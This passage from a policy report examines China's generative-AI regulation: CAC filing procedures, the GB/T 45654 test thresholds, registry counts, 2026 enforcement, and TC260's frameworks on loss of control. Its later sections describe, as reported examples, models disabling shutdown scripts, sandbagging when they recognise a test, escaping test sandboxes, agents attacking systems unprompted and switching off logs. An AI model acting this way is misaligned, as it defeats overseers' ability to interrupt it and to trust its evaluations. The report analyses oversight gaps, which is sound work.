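Earlier research on the Cybersecurity Law had found that other agencies could barely influence a text when the CAC led the drafting. Brussee tested this on a larger scale by comparing 25 CAC documents from 2014 to 2023 with the drafts the agency had published for comment. One of his measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. A score of 1 means that both texts use exactly the same words.

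The CAC seems more willing to compromise on subjects further from its central concerns. The median score was 0.78 on subjects where Brussee judged the CAC to have strong preferences, such as censorship and critical infrastructure. It was 0.53 on subjects where he expected weaker preferences, such as consumers' personal data, which means the final texts differed more from the drafts. He put AI between the two groups.

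Texts also changed more when more agencies issued them, which suggests that the other agencies had some influence. The correlation between the number of agencies and similarity was −0.25 on the Jaccard measure and −0.38 on a measure that compares how often words occur. With only 25 pairs, the first figure could easily be due to chance, and the second is borderline. Leaving out one document, a set of cybersecurity review measures that 13 agencies issued with few changes, makes the pattern much stronger, but it also overstates the result because that document is a real exception. The figures also cannot show whether agencies changed a text because they were going to sign it or agreed to sign it because it had changed.

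Brussee's data showed no clear effect of public controversy, but he measured only what changed after the CAC published a draft. The outcry over couriers that Sheehan describes came almost a year before the draft was published, so the two findings are compatible, and public pressure can still explain how a clause got into a draft. Brussee also had to guess which subjects were controversial, because the CAC does not publish the comments it receives.

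It is less useful for explaining which agency wrote the rules, although Sheehan considers the CAC unusually sensitive to public anger because its staff monitor and censor online discussion. An agency that sees a scandal developing can propose a response sooner than others, even when the scandal is about road accidents or someone's face in a video.

### Why ChatGPT fell to the CAC

Unlike a media platform, a language model can write computer code or summarise a laboratory report, so the science ministry was another plausible regulator. It was responsible for carrying out the State Council's 2017 plan for AI development, and in 2021 an expert committee connected with it had issued ethical norms under which humans should keep control of AI. But those norms were only guidance, and the ministry had not signed the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis.

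The CAC already had rules covering programs that generate text when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, having completed its deep synthesis rules five days earlier. Officials soon decided that these rules were inadequate. As Sheehan explains, the CAC had written them with deepfakes in mind, and labels that work for a fake video are less useful for text. The rules also applied only to services provided over the internet, which left out AI that runs offline. The new measures could fill these gaps and still use the existing registry. To lead, another ministry would have had to start from scratch in a field that the CAC already regulated.

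Generative AI also looked like an information problem to a government used to controlling publication. The Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes the first draft as a makeshift attempt to assert control over what language models produce while many companies were entering the market. Brussee points out that the draft's strict rule on provider responsibility was carried over from the regulation of online platforms and suited chatbots badly. A company whose chatbot generates a picture of a dragon cannot know whether the user will present it as a photograph, which would be false, or as an illustration of a folk tale, which would be unobjectionable.

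A reorganisation may also have weakened the science ministry. In early 2023, while the CAC was preparing its draft, the government moved some of the ministry's divisions and its control of research funds elsewhere. The same reform placed a new Party commission on science and technology inside the ministry, which Zhang expected to raise the ministry's standing. So the reorganisation could have hurt the ministry's short-term chances of leading without permanently reducing its influence.

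Sheehan infers from the contact details for public comments that the CAC's legal bureau drafted the first two sets of rules and its cybersecurity coordination bureau drafted the set on generative AI. The change of bureau could mean that the CAC saw language models as more than a content problem, but the generative AI draft still dealt largely with content.

### What the other agencies gained in 2023

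The CAC published the April draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in signing the final measures in July. They were the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, concluded that the CAC had a less prominent role in the final version.

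Under Article 16 of the final text, each of the seven agencies is to strengthen its management of generative AI within its own field. This confirmed that the CAC was not the only regulator, but the CAC kept algorithm filing and the others gained no comparable new instrument. The science ministry gained a reference to the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress in the measures' legal bases. The ministry is mainly responsible for that law, which supports research and innovation. New articles encouraged companies, universities and research institutes to work together, and promoted shared computing power, public training data and secure chips. These were aims of the agencies for planning, science and industry.

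Zhang describes these three agencies as a counterweight to the CAC and reads the final measures as a sign that supporters of AI development had gained the upper hand. She argues more broadly that Chinese law often works as a signal, and that investors, courts and local officials learn more about the leadership's wishes from a text that several agencies have agreed on than from a statement by one of them. In her reading, the government used the 2023 measures to keep strict control over information while promising leniency on most other things. Her account adds to Sheehan's more than it contradicts it, since he too lists technological leadership among the government's aims and describes hard bargaining between agencies.

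The measures fit Brussee's reading. In her comparison, they were the second most heavily amended text and had the second-most issuing agencies. But she infers the agencies' positions from their usual missions and from changes to the text, because no record of the negotiations is public. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* finds further support in the list of signatories, where the planning commission and the science ministry come before the industry and police ministries. This is weak evidence because the State Council's standard list of ministries uses the same order.

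Companies and scholars also helped shape the result. Chinese experts published criticisms of the draft and sent them to the CAC. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, a comment from the German think tank MERICS, took the final text as proof that the agency had listened to the public and to industry. Brussee agrees that comments mattered, but only because they matched a concern that officials already had. Companies could argue that falling behind the United States in AI was itself a threat to national security, which an agency that put security first could accept without changing its priorities. Brussee adds that some changes may have come from closed-door talks during the same weeks, so the text alone doesn't show who won which concession.

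The exemption for research and private use came out of this bargaining. In the accounts of Zhang, Brussee and the Asia Society, the dispute was about how to control content without holding back the industry, and the exemption suited both sides because developers could work freely while the CAC kept control of what the public would see. The exemption is therefore poor evidence that officials considered the danger of losing control of an unreleased system and decided to accept it.

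## How filing and security self-assessment work in practice

Suppose a company in Hangzhou, Zhejiang province, has trained a language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot that can also search the web and rank the results. The company has to go through two procedures. One puts its algorithms on record with the CAC's central office. The other covers the generative AI service and starts at the CAC's Zhejiang office. Some accounts treat the two as a single system, which makes it hard to tell how many services have filed and how closely officials check them.

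### Two filings for one chatbot

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, call this arrangement "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. In their example, the provider of a product with a generative component, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm files the search and ranking algorithms centrally and the generative component with the province. They also write that generative algorithms have to go into the central registry, and the registry contains thousands of them. The two filings therefore overlap more than the example suggests, and the Hangzhou company should expect to file all three algorithms centrally and the chatbot again in Zhejiang.

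Algorithm filing takes place entirely online. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, sort the required information into three groups:

- **The company:** its business licence, the identity of its legal representative and of the employee responsible for the algorithm, a signed commitment to comply, and the filing or licence that every Chinese website needs.
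- **The algorithm:** its type and purpose, its data sources, architecture and logic, the measures against its risks, and the security self-assessment report.
- **The product:** how users reach the function, how many use it each month, whether they can turn off personalisation, and how it protects minors.

The CAC supplies a different self-assessment template for each of seven types of algorithm. The template for ranking algorithms covers the diversity of content, and the one for scheduling algorithms, which applies to the couriers' case, covers how the company evaluates the algorithm's decisions. A chatbot provider must report on model and data security, users' rights and how it handles content. A firm that only supplies generative technology to other businesses fills in a version without the content section. Officials then make what Pi and colleagues call a procedural check, in line with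 the 2022 rules.

The generative AI filing is more demanding. The company adds its service agreement, the rules it gave its data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also deals with the provincial office in person. Officials can question the company, test the chatbot, ask for changes and test it again. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this offline stage, so a company can cite few rules if the consultations drag on. According to Yin and colleagues, reviewers tend to be more cautious about products that rely on foreign cloud services, because those services fall outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack controls on banned content.

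The average filing time in Beijing has fallen to two months. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a report of a city press conference, links the drop to one-to-one guidance for applicants. Beijing had 216 filed models by then, more than a quarter of the national total, so its office's practices affect much of the industry.

Officials publish little about their own tests. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify a company's documents, or whether they have enough skilled staff to do so. A review clearly takes place, but outsiders cannot tell how hard it is to pass.

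The company applies in its province, but the filing is complete only when the national CAC has accepted it. The chatbot then receives a number. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice listing new filings, requires a live service to show the model's name and this number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

The company must report any change to its filed information within ten working days, and it must cancel the filing of a recommendation service within twenty working days of closing it. The current test standard also calls for a new in-house assessment after an "important" update to the model, but it does not define "important", so the company largely decides which updates qualify. In September and October 2026 the CAC announced 133 new generative AI filings and a change to only one existing filing, although the list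 already had more than 1,100 services. Chinese developers update their models often, so most updates evidently do not lead to a public change in the filing. Companies may still be telling officials about updates that do not appear in the public notices.

### Registering an app built on a filed model

A travel agency that wants to put the Hangzhou company's model into its own app only has to register the app with the local CAC office, as long as the app calls the model directly, through a programming interface or in some other way. Registration is mainly for record-keeping, and officials do not substantively review the app beforehand. The app then receives its own number to display.

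This saves work because officials do not have to test the same model hundreds of times, but it also means many products rely on a single review. The agency might give the model access to a booking system and customers' payment details, which the model did not have when the Hangzhou company tested its answers. The local office may ask about this, but the published description of registration does not require a new test of the model with those tools.

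### What the regulator sees

The public record of an algorithm filing gives only the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, the main purpose and the filing number. The regulator also receives the self-assessment, the technical description and, for a large model, the test questions and blocked keywords. According to Yin and colleagues, companies also have to disclose information about risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness tests. An outside researcher can therefore find out that a chatbot has been through the procedure, but not what its provider found when testing it.

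Even the public part is awkward to search because the CAC releases the algorithm entries in batches as Word documents, which users have to download and combine first.

Pi and colleagues compare this with Britain's register of algorithms in central government, which is designed in nearly the opposite way. British departments publish detailed descriptions in a searchable database, but nobody reviews the entries, and a department can use an unregistered tool without penalty. An impact assessment promised in 2022 for a police tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse was still missing from the tool's entry in 2025. The Chinese regulator learns more and can block a product, but outsiders are less likely to notice what it has missed.

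The documents that Pi and colleagues list do not include the model's weights or any account of how the company uses the model internally. Officials learn about a model mostly from the developer's documents and from using the service themselves.

### The test standard

The self-assessment for generative AI first followed TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. The successor to that standard, which took effect in November 2025, is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). This is a recommended standard, but its introduction lists filing and registration among its uses, and Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark that companies have to meet in practice. It mainly targets services that meet the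 public-opinion trigger.

Both versions contain the same list of 31 risks and nearly the same numbers. The table gives those of the 2025 version.

| What the company prepares or checks | Minimum size | Coverage | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | 17 of the 31 risks | None |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each medium | 29 risks | 96% acceptable |
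| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data for each medium | 29 risks | 98% acceptable |
| Questions that test the model's answers | Bank of 2,000; 1,000 drawn for a check by people and 1,000 for a check by software | All 31 risks | 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500; 300 drawn | 17 risks | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500; 300 drawn | Chinese politics, culture and history; gender, age, occupation and health | At most 5% refused |

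The test in the last row stops companies from passing by making their chatbots refuse too many questions. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese history would never produce a banned answer, but it would fail this test. The company must also check each source of training data before collecting from it and again afterwards. It may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that covers the first 29 risks.

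The company writes its own questions. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. It must update the bank at least once a month and cover each language and medium that the service supports. Under the 2024 version, it could do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. If it did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge of the assessment's legal part all had to sign the report. The report marked every provision as met, not met or not applicable, with reasons. A company could also report that it only partly met the requirements, and the standard does not state that this would stop it from filing.

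The 90 per cent test applies to the model's output before any filter has changed it, so the company cannot pass by putting a strong filter around a badly behaved model. In this respect the standard tests the model itself, even though the legal duty to file applies to the service.

A high score can still be misleading. The standard suggests, as one way to make a model safer, building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using them to improve the model and then retesting the model. It does not require the company to keep those questions out of the final assessment, so a model could score well partly because the company used the same questions to improve it. Officials could detect this by asking questions the company has never seen, but it is not known how often they do.

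### What the 31 risks cover

The list divides the risks into five groups. Eight risks are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or pornography, and harming the country's image. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, including breaches of copyright and trade secrets. Seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers, which matter most in services such as medical advice or automatic control.

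None of the 31 risks describes an AI system acting against its operators' intentions. The list is about "training data and generated content". A few items, such as using algorithms for unfair competition or endangering someone's health, could involve conduct as well as words. But unfair competition is something a company does, and the standard's checks for both risks cover training data and answers to questions.

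Some requirements outside the list deal more directly with the model and the system around it. Developers must check regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently when it receives a certain input. They must keep the computers used for training separate from those that run the service, to prevent leaks and improper access. A service used for automatic control or critical infrastructure needs protection suited to the risk. These are useful precautions, but the assessor mostly checks them by reading documents. For backdoors, the assessor looks for a detection plan and records of its use. The standard does not require anyone to find out whether a model with access to tools would try to get round a restriction.

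The 2024 version did tell providers to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. However, this warning was in chapter 4, and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8. It had no test or pass mark, and companies did not have to report on it. The 2025 version omits the warning. This is only weak evidence that TC260 had lost interest, because its risk framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control directly.

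Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, also conclude that current rules mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophic risks. They are more hopeful about the standard's numerical thresholds, which they take as a sign that regulators are willing to set "capability-based" safety standards. That seems too generous, because the thresholds count unacceptable answers and do not measure what a model can do. A very capable model could pass easily, while a weak one could fail because it repeats insults from its training data.

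### What a sample of 1,000 answers can reveal

Suppose that the Hangzhou company's model does something dangerous in one answer out of every 10,000, at random. The chance that one answer will not show the behaviour is 0.9999. The chance that none of 1,000 independent answers will show it is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.905. The sample therefore has this chance of revealing the behaviour at least once:

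1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5 per cent.

Using the whole bank of 2,000 questions raises the chance to about 18 per cent. The company would need roughly 30,000 questions for a 95 per cent chance. If the chatbot gives a million answers a day after launch, about 100 of them will show the behaviour. Even a tester who finds no case in 1,000 answers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about three in 1,000.

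The sample is large enough to show whether a chatbot often produces banned content, which is the test's purpose. A model that gives unacceptable answers 12 per cent of the time has only about a 3 per cent chance of reaching the 90 per cent pass mark on 1,000 questions. At 8 per cent, it will almost always pass.

The pass mark also makes rare behaviour harder to catch. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, so one that behaved dangerously once in an otherwise clean test would pass with 99.9 per cent. If the behaviour was not among the 31 risks, the tester would have no reason to count it as a failure. A conscientious tester might report it anyway, but the standard does not require this.

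The calculation assumes that test questions resemble ordinary use, but they are meant to provoke banned content. The test will find the rare behaviour more often than the formula predicts if those questions also provoke it, and less often if the behaviour arises in quite different situations, such as long programming tasks.

For some behaviour the chance is zero. For example, a coding agent might switch off the log that records its actions, but a question-and-answer test has no log to switch off. The formula becomes 1 − 1^n, which is zero however many questions the tester asks. Asking the model whether it would disable a log might be informative, but a model can give the right answer and act differently during a task. To see the behaviour, the tester has to give the model tools and a realistic task, let it work for long enough, and record what it does.

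### What the algorithm registry contains

In the fullest recent count of algorithm filings, Pi and colleagues found that the Chinese registry had 5,822 separate entries from 3,787 companies and other bodies by November 2025. They analysed the entries that the Chinese and British governments had published, and compared 17 official documents from China with nine from Britain on the registers' aims, legal basis, scope, information requirements and publication.

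Most of these bodies (76 per cent) had filed only one algorithm. Tencent had the most, with 33 entries, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. Filings rose sharply from mid-2023, and almost all of the growth came from generative AI. By 2025 generative AI made up nearly 88 per cent of the registry, according to the study, though the two categories it reports, services offered to users (67.3 per cent) and technical support (20.0 per cent), add up to 87.3 per cent. The CAC calls this type "generated/synthetic" and includes deepfake tools in it, so the share for chatbots alone must be lower.

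Subsidies may have inflated the number of filings. Several local governments reward companies for successful filings, and Shenzhen has offered up to one million yuan for each algorithm. This gives companies with borderline products a good reason to file even if regulators would not have required it. The registry therefore better reflects how many companies find filing worthwhile than how many influential algorithms China has.

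Pi and colleagues mainly find that the Chinese system works as approval before a product reaches the market. Companies that do not file may be unable to launch a product or may have to take it down. Some app stores ask for an algorithm number before they list an app. But the study relies on public documents and contains no data on refusals. Its comparison of the two procedures also suggests that the finding applies much better to generative AI filing, where officials test the service, than to algorithm filing, where they check documents and a company may even file shortly after launch.

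A public entry reveals little about a model. DeepSeek, for example, had two entries by November 2025. The first appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company launched the model that made it famous. The entry does not show whether officials had seen that model or an earlier one.

### Why the published totals differ

The CAC publishes a separate list of services that have completed the generative AI filing and reports how many apps local offices have registered. The totals are much lower than the algorithm registry's but have grown quickly.

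| End of | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2024 totals were calculated by subtracting the 2025 additions from the 2025 totals. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives the February totals, and a later Digital Policy Alert entry gives the additions for March and April. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the June totals, and another Yicai report gives those for August. The October figures come from the CAC's November notice. Each total equals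 the previous one plus the additions announced in between.

In the first ten months of 2026, 497 services filed and 520 apps registered, compared with 446 and 330 in all of 2025. Registrations have grown faster, as one would expect when more companies build on existing models instead of training their own. The list now includes more than website chatbots. Of the 133 services filed in September and October, three run on the phone itself and one offers human-like interaction.

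A paper that gives a total of a few hundred is probably counting services on the generative AI list, perhaps at an earlier date, while Pi and colleagues count 5,822 algorithms in the central registry, so the two totals need not conflict. The registry total is higher because one service can contain several algorithms, and because the registry also includes technical suppliers and recommendation and search algorithms that don't generate content.

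These differences do not explain the whole gap. About 3,900 entries in the registry are for generative or synthetic services offered to users, but at the end of 2025 only 1,183 services and apps had filed or registered under the generative AI measures. Some of the others are probably deepfake tools or similar products that needed only the algorithm filing. Others may have closed, or may have filed an algorithm online and never gone through the harder procedure. Pi and colleagues did not match the two lists, so the size of each group is unknown.

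### Enforcement in 2026

The CAC began a national campaign against misuse of AI in April 2026, and failure to file or register a model was among the first targets. By early July, according to Xinhua, officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, and had removed over six million pieces of illegal content and nine open-source datasets. That is more than six times as many products as there are services and apps on the generative AI lists, but the campaign also covered missing labels, weak content filters and poisoned training data. The announcement does not give the number of unfiled products. It also does not describe the agents or suggest that any of them had escaped their operators' control.

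Companies and local offices also shared the work of the campaign. Huawei added a check of filings and labels to its app store, which may block an unfiled chatbot without any official having reviewed it. Zhejiang's office examined models' content screening and the safety of their training data, and had the models tested repeatedly after corrections. This is some evidence that officials look at models again once a service is running. The campaign's next phase was to target false information, violent and vulgar material, impersonation, harm to minors and paid online commenters.

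In September 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China published two cases of smaller providers that had not carried out the required security assessment. A company in Sichuan ran a WeChat mini-program that offered AI chat and image generation. It had also put no visible or hidden labels on the output, and officials ordered the program offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several other firms' models. It received a warning and an order to correct the problem and discipline those responsible.

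In both cases the CAC cited the 2018 rules on public opinion and social mobilisation. The 2023 measures leave open whether a chatbot can meet the test in those rules, but officials evidently think it can. Pi and colleagues likewise report that in practice the filing duty covers all AI services open to the public. The Jiangsu case also shows that using someone else's models does not exempt a company from an assessment.

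The penalties were mild, and the CAC's reason for each was a risk to "content security". The other eight cases in the batch dealt with matters such as hacked websites, stolen data and the unlawful collection of customers' facial data, and none concerned the behaviour of an AI model.

Criminal law can bring much heavier consequences. Yin and colleagues report that prosecutors have charged the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, over AI-generated pornographic content. Yin and colleagues expect officials to concentrate on unfiled services that have many users or produce illegal content. An unfiled model that a company runs only for its own staff would have neither feature, and no app store would check it.

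## What official documents say about loss of control

TC260 left loss of control out of its test standard for chatbots and covers it instead in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. It published the latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), four days after Wagner and Lindblad's report on the regulator's warning. Between the first version and the third, loss of control went from one item in a list of ethical problems to a guiding principle with concrete examples. The framework is still advisory, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law.

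### Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0

TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024 to help carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi Jinping announced in 2023. The English text is in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. TC260 divided AI risks into those inherent in the technology and those from its use, and put loss of control among the ethical problems in the second group. It described a future AI that might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted at the time that the framework included "frontier risks", meaning dangers from the most capable models.

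To address ethical risks of this kind, TC260 recommended emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other fields that affect public safety. These controls would help a power company whose AI had malfunctioned, but they would do little about a model that escaped from its developer, because they would be installed only where AI is used.

TC260 went further in another Framework 1.0 proposal, which suggested registering AI systems whose computing power and reasoning ability had passed a certain threshold, as well as systems in particular industries. This system-level rule would have applied to a system because of what it can do, so it could have covered a model that nobody outside the company used. But TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, and the CAC's binding rules since then have covered only services for the public.

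Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it kept the overall structure but refined the classification and added principles for grading risks. It also gave more attention to "derivative" risks, meaning AI's wider effects on areas such as jobs and ethics, and now classed loss of control as one of them.

The more important change was a new governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, which China Daily (2025) described as a significant shift from the first version. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a "major leap" in thinking about governance, because the framework now aimed to keep the technology under human control as well as to prevent particular harms. Wang said the framework was also meant to protect humanity's long-term survival.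 The CAC published this commentary on its own website, so it was at least content for people to read the framework that way.

The CAC also guided the work on Framework 2.0. TC260 released it with the national computer emergency response centre (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence while it was in no hurry to follow its generative AI rules with more binding ones. The CAC has since issued binding measures on human-like AI, but the description still fits its approach to loss of control.

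### How Framework 3.0 describes the risk

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. It had brought together research institutes and companies to write the framework, including the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In an interview for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng attributed the new version to a change in the technology. Wen said that since late 2025 large models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks as agents, and that what an agent does online can now affect the physical world.

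TC260 also writes in the preface that AI already shows a tendency to speed up its own progress, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next generation. TC260 leaves open whether the speed and direction of this acceleration will go beyond human foresight and control, but says the question calls for "attention and vigilance".

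This matters for the scope of regulation because self-improvement takes place inside AI companies, mostly before any release. But a call for vigilance does not restrict anyone, and some Chinese developers are openly pursuing the self-improvement that worries TC260. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong.

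Framework 3.0 keeps the principle of preventing loss of control and makes it more specific. TC260 calls for stronger measures against prominent risks "such as agents' behaviour going out of control". It wants a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times.

Most of that list comes from Xi Jinping, who called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. TC260 took his wording, which was about AI safety in general, and applied it to loss of control. This gives the principle some political cover, but it is weak evidence that Xi personally asked for rules on runaway AI, since Chinese officials routinely use the leader's words in policy documents.

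The third version also changes the classification, and control risk now appears in all three groups. The derivative risks still include the possibility that AI escapes human control. The risks of using AI now include agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative. The inherent risks include an entry headed "behaviour deviating from expectations", which treats the problem as a defect that a model may already have.

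That entry comes closer than any other in an official Chinese framework to what AI safety researchers mean by control risk. TC260 warns that a model may break rules to complete a task or reach a goal, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round safeguards. The model may also deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A model could do all this simply by pursuing its task too single-mindedly, without the self-awareness described in Framework 1.0.

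A box below the entry gives examples from "industry reports":

- **Refusing shutdown:** some models received an order to stop and carried on with their task, after changing or disabling the script that would have shut them down.
- **Deceiving evaluators:** some models noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- **Breaking out:** models exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, got past its isolation and intruded into real systems outside.

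TC260 does not name the models or the reports, and nothing in the box indicates that Chinese officials had reproduced the behaviour in Chinese models. The box is good evidence that TC260 takes the behaviour seriously, but it adds little evidence that the behaviour occurs.

TC260 concludes from these examples that such behaviour challenges operators' ability to control and interrupt AI, as well as the validity of safety evaluations. The problem with evaluations affects the CAC's self-assessment procedure. If a model can recognise the test and behave differently in it, passing is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, even for dangers that the questions cover.

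Framework 3.0 also gives reasons why existing safeguards may fail. Training may not have been thorough enough for a model to adopt its safety rules. TC260 does not present either closed or open models as the safe choice. Only the developer can inspect a closed model, so outsiders have difficulty auditing its safeguards. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so users may remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot send a correction to every copy.

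### Agents that attack, and agents under attack

The entry on autonomous cyberattacks describes an agent with a legitimate task that oversteps its rules, forms an intention to attack and breaks into an information system without being told to. TC260 warns that in serious cases this could cause large cybersecurity incidents with no warning. It explains that when companies let agents use networks, run programs and change files, a fault in the model's reasoning can lead directly to a real action if the agent is poorly constrained, isolated or monitored.

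Much of what Framework 3.0 lists under "agent safety" concerns ordinary security problems rather than loss of control. Hackers may steal an agent's login details, tamper with the tools it uses or plant false information in its memory. A company may give an agent more permissions than it needs. The usual remedy is to keep intruders out and limit access. These problems overlap with control risk because an agent with too many permissions can do more damage, whether the cause is a hacker or the agent's own planning. TC260's entry on reasoning and planning covers both agents that misunderstand an instruction and agents whose goals an attacker has hijacked.

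Framework 3.0 has separate entries for robots. TC260 warns that if one machine in a warehouse or one drone in a group goes out of control, the fault can spread to the rest and paralyse the whole system. "Out of control" here can mean just a broken sensor or a bad connection. Because the framework uses the term this broadly, counting its uses would exaggerate how much attention it gives to loss of control in the narrower sense.

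Control risk is also just one concern among many. The group of inherent risks alone has 17 entries, ranging from inaccurate personal information to foreign export controls on chips. The opening principles make innovation and development the "first priority". On catastrophic risks, TC260 promises to study guidelines that could win broad agreement, but it does not propose any.

### What Framework 3.0 asks of companies and officials

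Framework 3.0 has separate guidelines for developers of models and algorithms, for those who build and deploy applications, for those who operate them, and for users. The developer guidelines are relevant even to a company that uses its model only among its own staff, a case the CAC's generative AI measures don't cover. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that companies should build safety requirements into the design, development, launch, operation and retirement of a product, and have emergency procedures for detecting, locating and handling problems.

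The framework says government departments should improve rules and standards and strengthen monitoring and assessment. It also calls for "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out new technology under supervision with some tolerance for mistakes. TC260 also uses "sandbox" in a different sense, for technical environments that isolate a model from other computers. A regulatory sandbox might give officials an early look at a powerful system, but it does not by itself prevent the system from reaching the internet.

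The length of each part gives a rough idea of TC260's priorities. The guidelines for model developers take up about two of the 48 pages in the Chinese version, while an appendix on how organisations should manage the risks of agents takes up nine, more than the whole classification of risks in using AI. These priorities may be sensible, because control risk is most likely to cause damage soon through agents. They also suit a committee with a background in cybersecurity, which is used to dealing with permissions and access.

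TC260 grades risks by the setting in which an AI system works, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. It calls for stronger measures at higher grades. Of these criteria, only intelligence is mainly a property of the system itself. A very capable coding agent used by twenty engineers inside one company would score high on intelligence and low on scale, while a simple chatbot with fifty million users would score low on intelligence and high on scale. If one high score is enough for a high grade, the grading can identify a dangerous internal system, but if assessors average the scores, low scale could hide the danger.

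Two people from bodies that helped write the framework told CCTV News how testing should work and what it lacks. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies wanted tests that change with the technology and the setting and continue throughout the process. Li would combine companies' own assessments with third-party checks and with reviews and spot checks by regulators. Repeated tests in varied settings would make it harder for a model to detect when it is being tested, and outside checks would reduce reliance on a company's own report.

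Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged that regular professional testing was still missing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Wang also wanted better ways of handling risks that span AI, data security and personal information. Guardrails are relevant to control risk, but Wang did not mention tests of whether a model resists shutdown or deceives its evaluators. The regulator's technical staff evidently have more basic testing problems to solve first.

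The framework itself imposes no consequences on a company that does none of this. Wen told CCTV News that it was guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators could use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, and that following it could earn a company its customers' trust. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes the framework to "the Chinese government", which makes it sound like a regulation.

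Officials could plausibly use TC260's recommendations as a yardstick for a public chatbot, because its provider already has binding security duties and the recommendations could help them decide whether it did enough. This works less well for an unreleased model. However detailed the recommendations are, officials can't use them to judge whether a developer met its duty to keep the model under control if no binding rule creates that duty.

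### The May 2026 Opinions on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry announced the *Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents*. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives their definition of an agent as an intelligent system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. The definition is based on what the system can do and does not mention the public, so it would cover a coding agent used only inside a company as well as an assistant on a phone.

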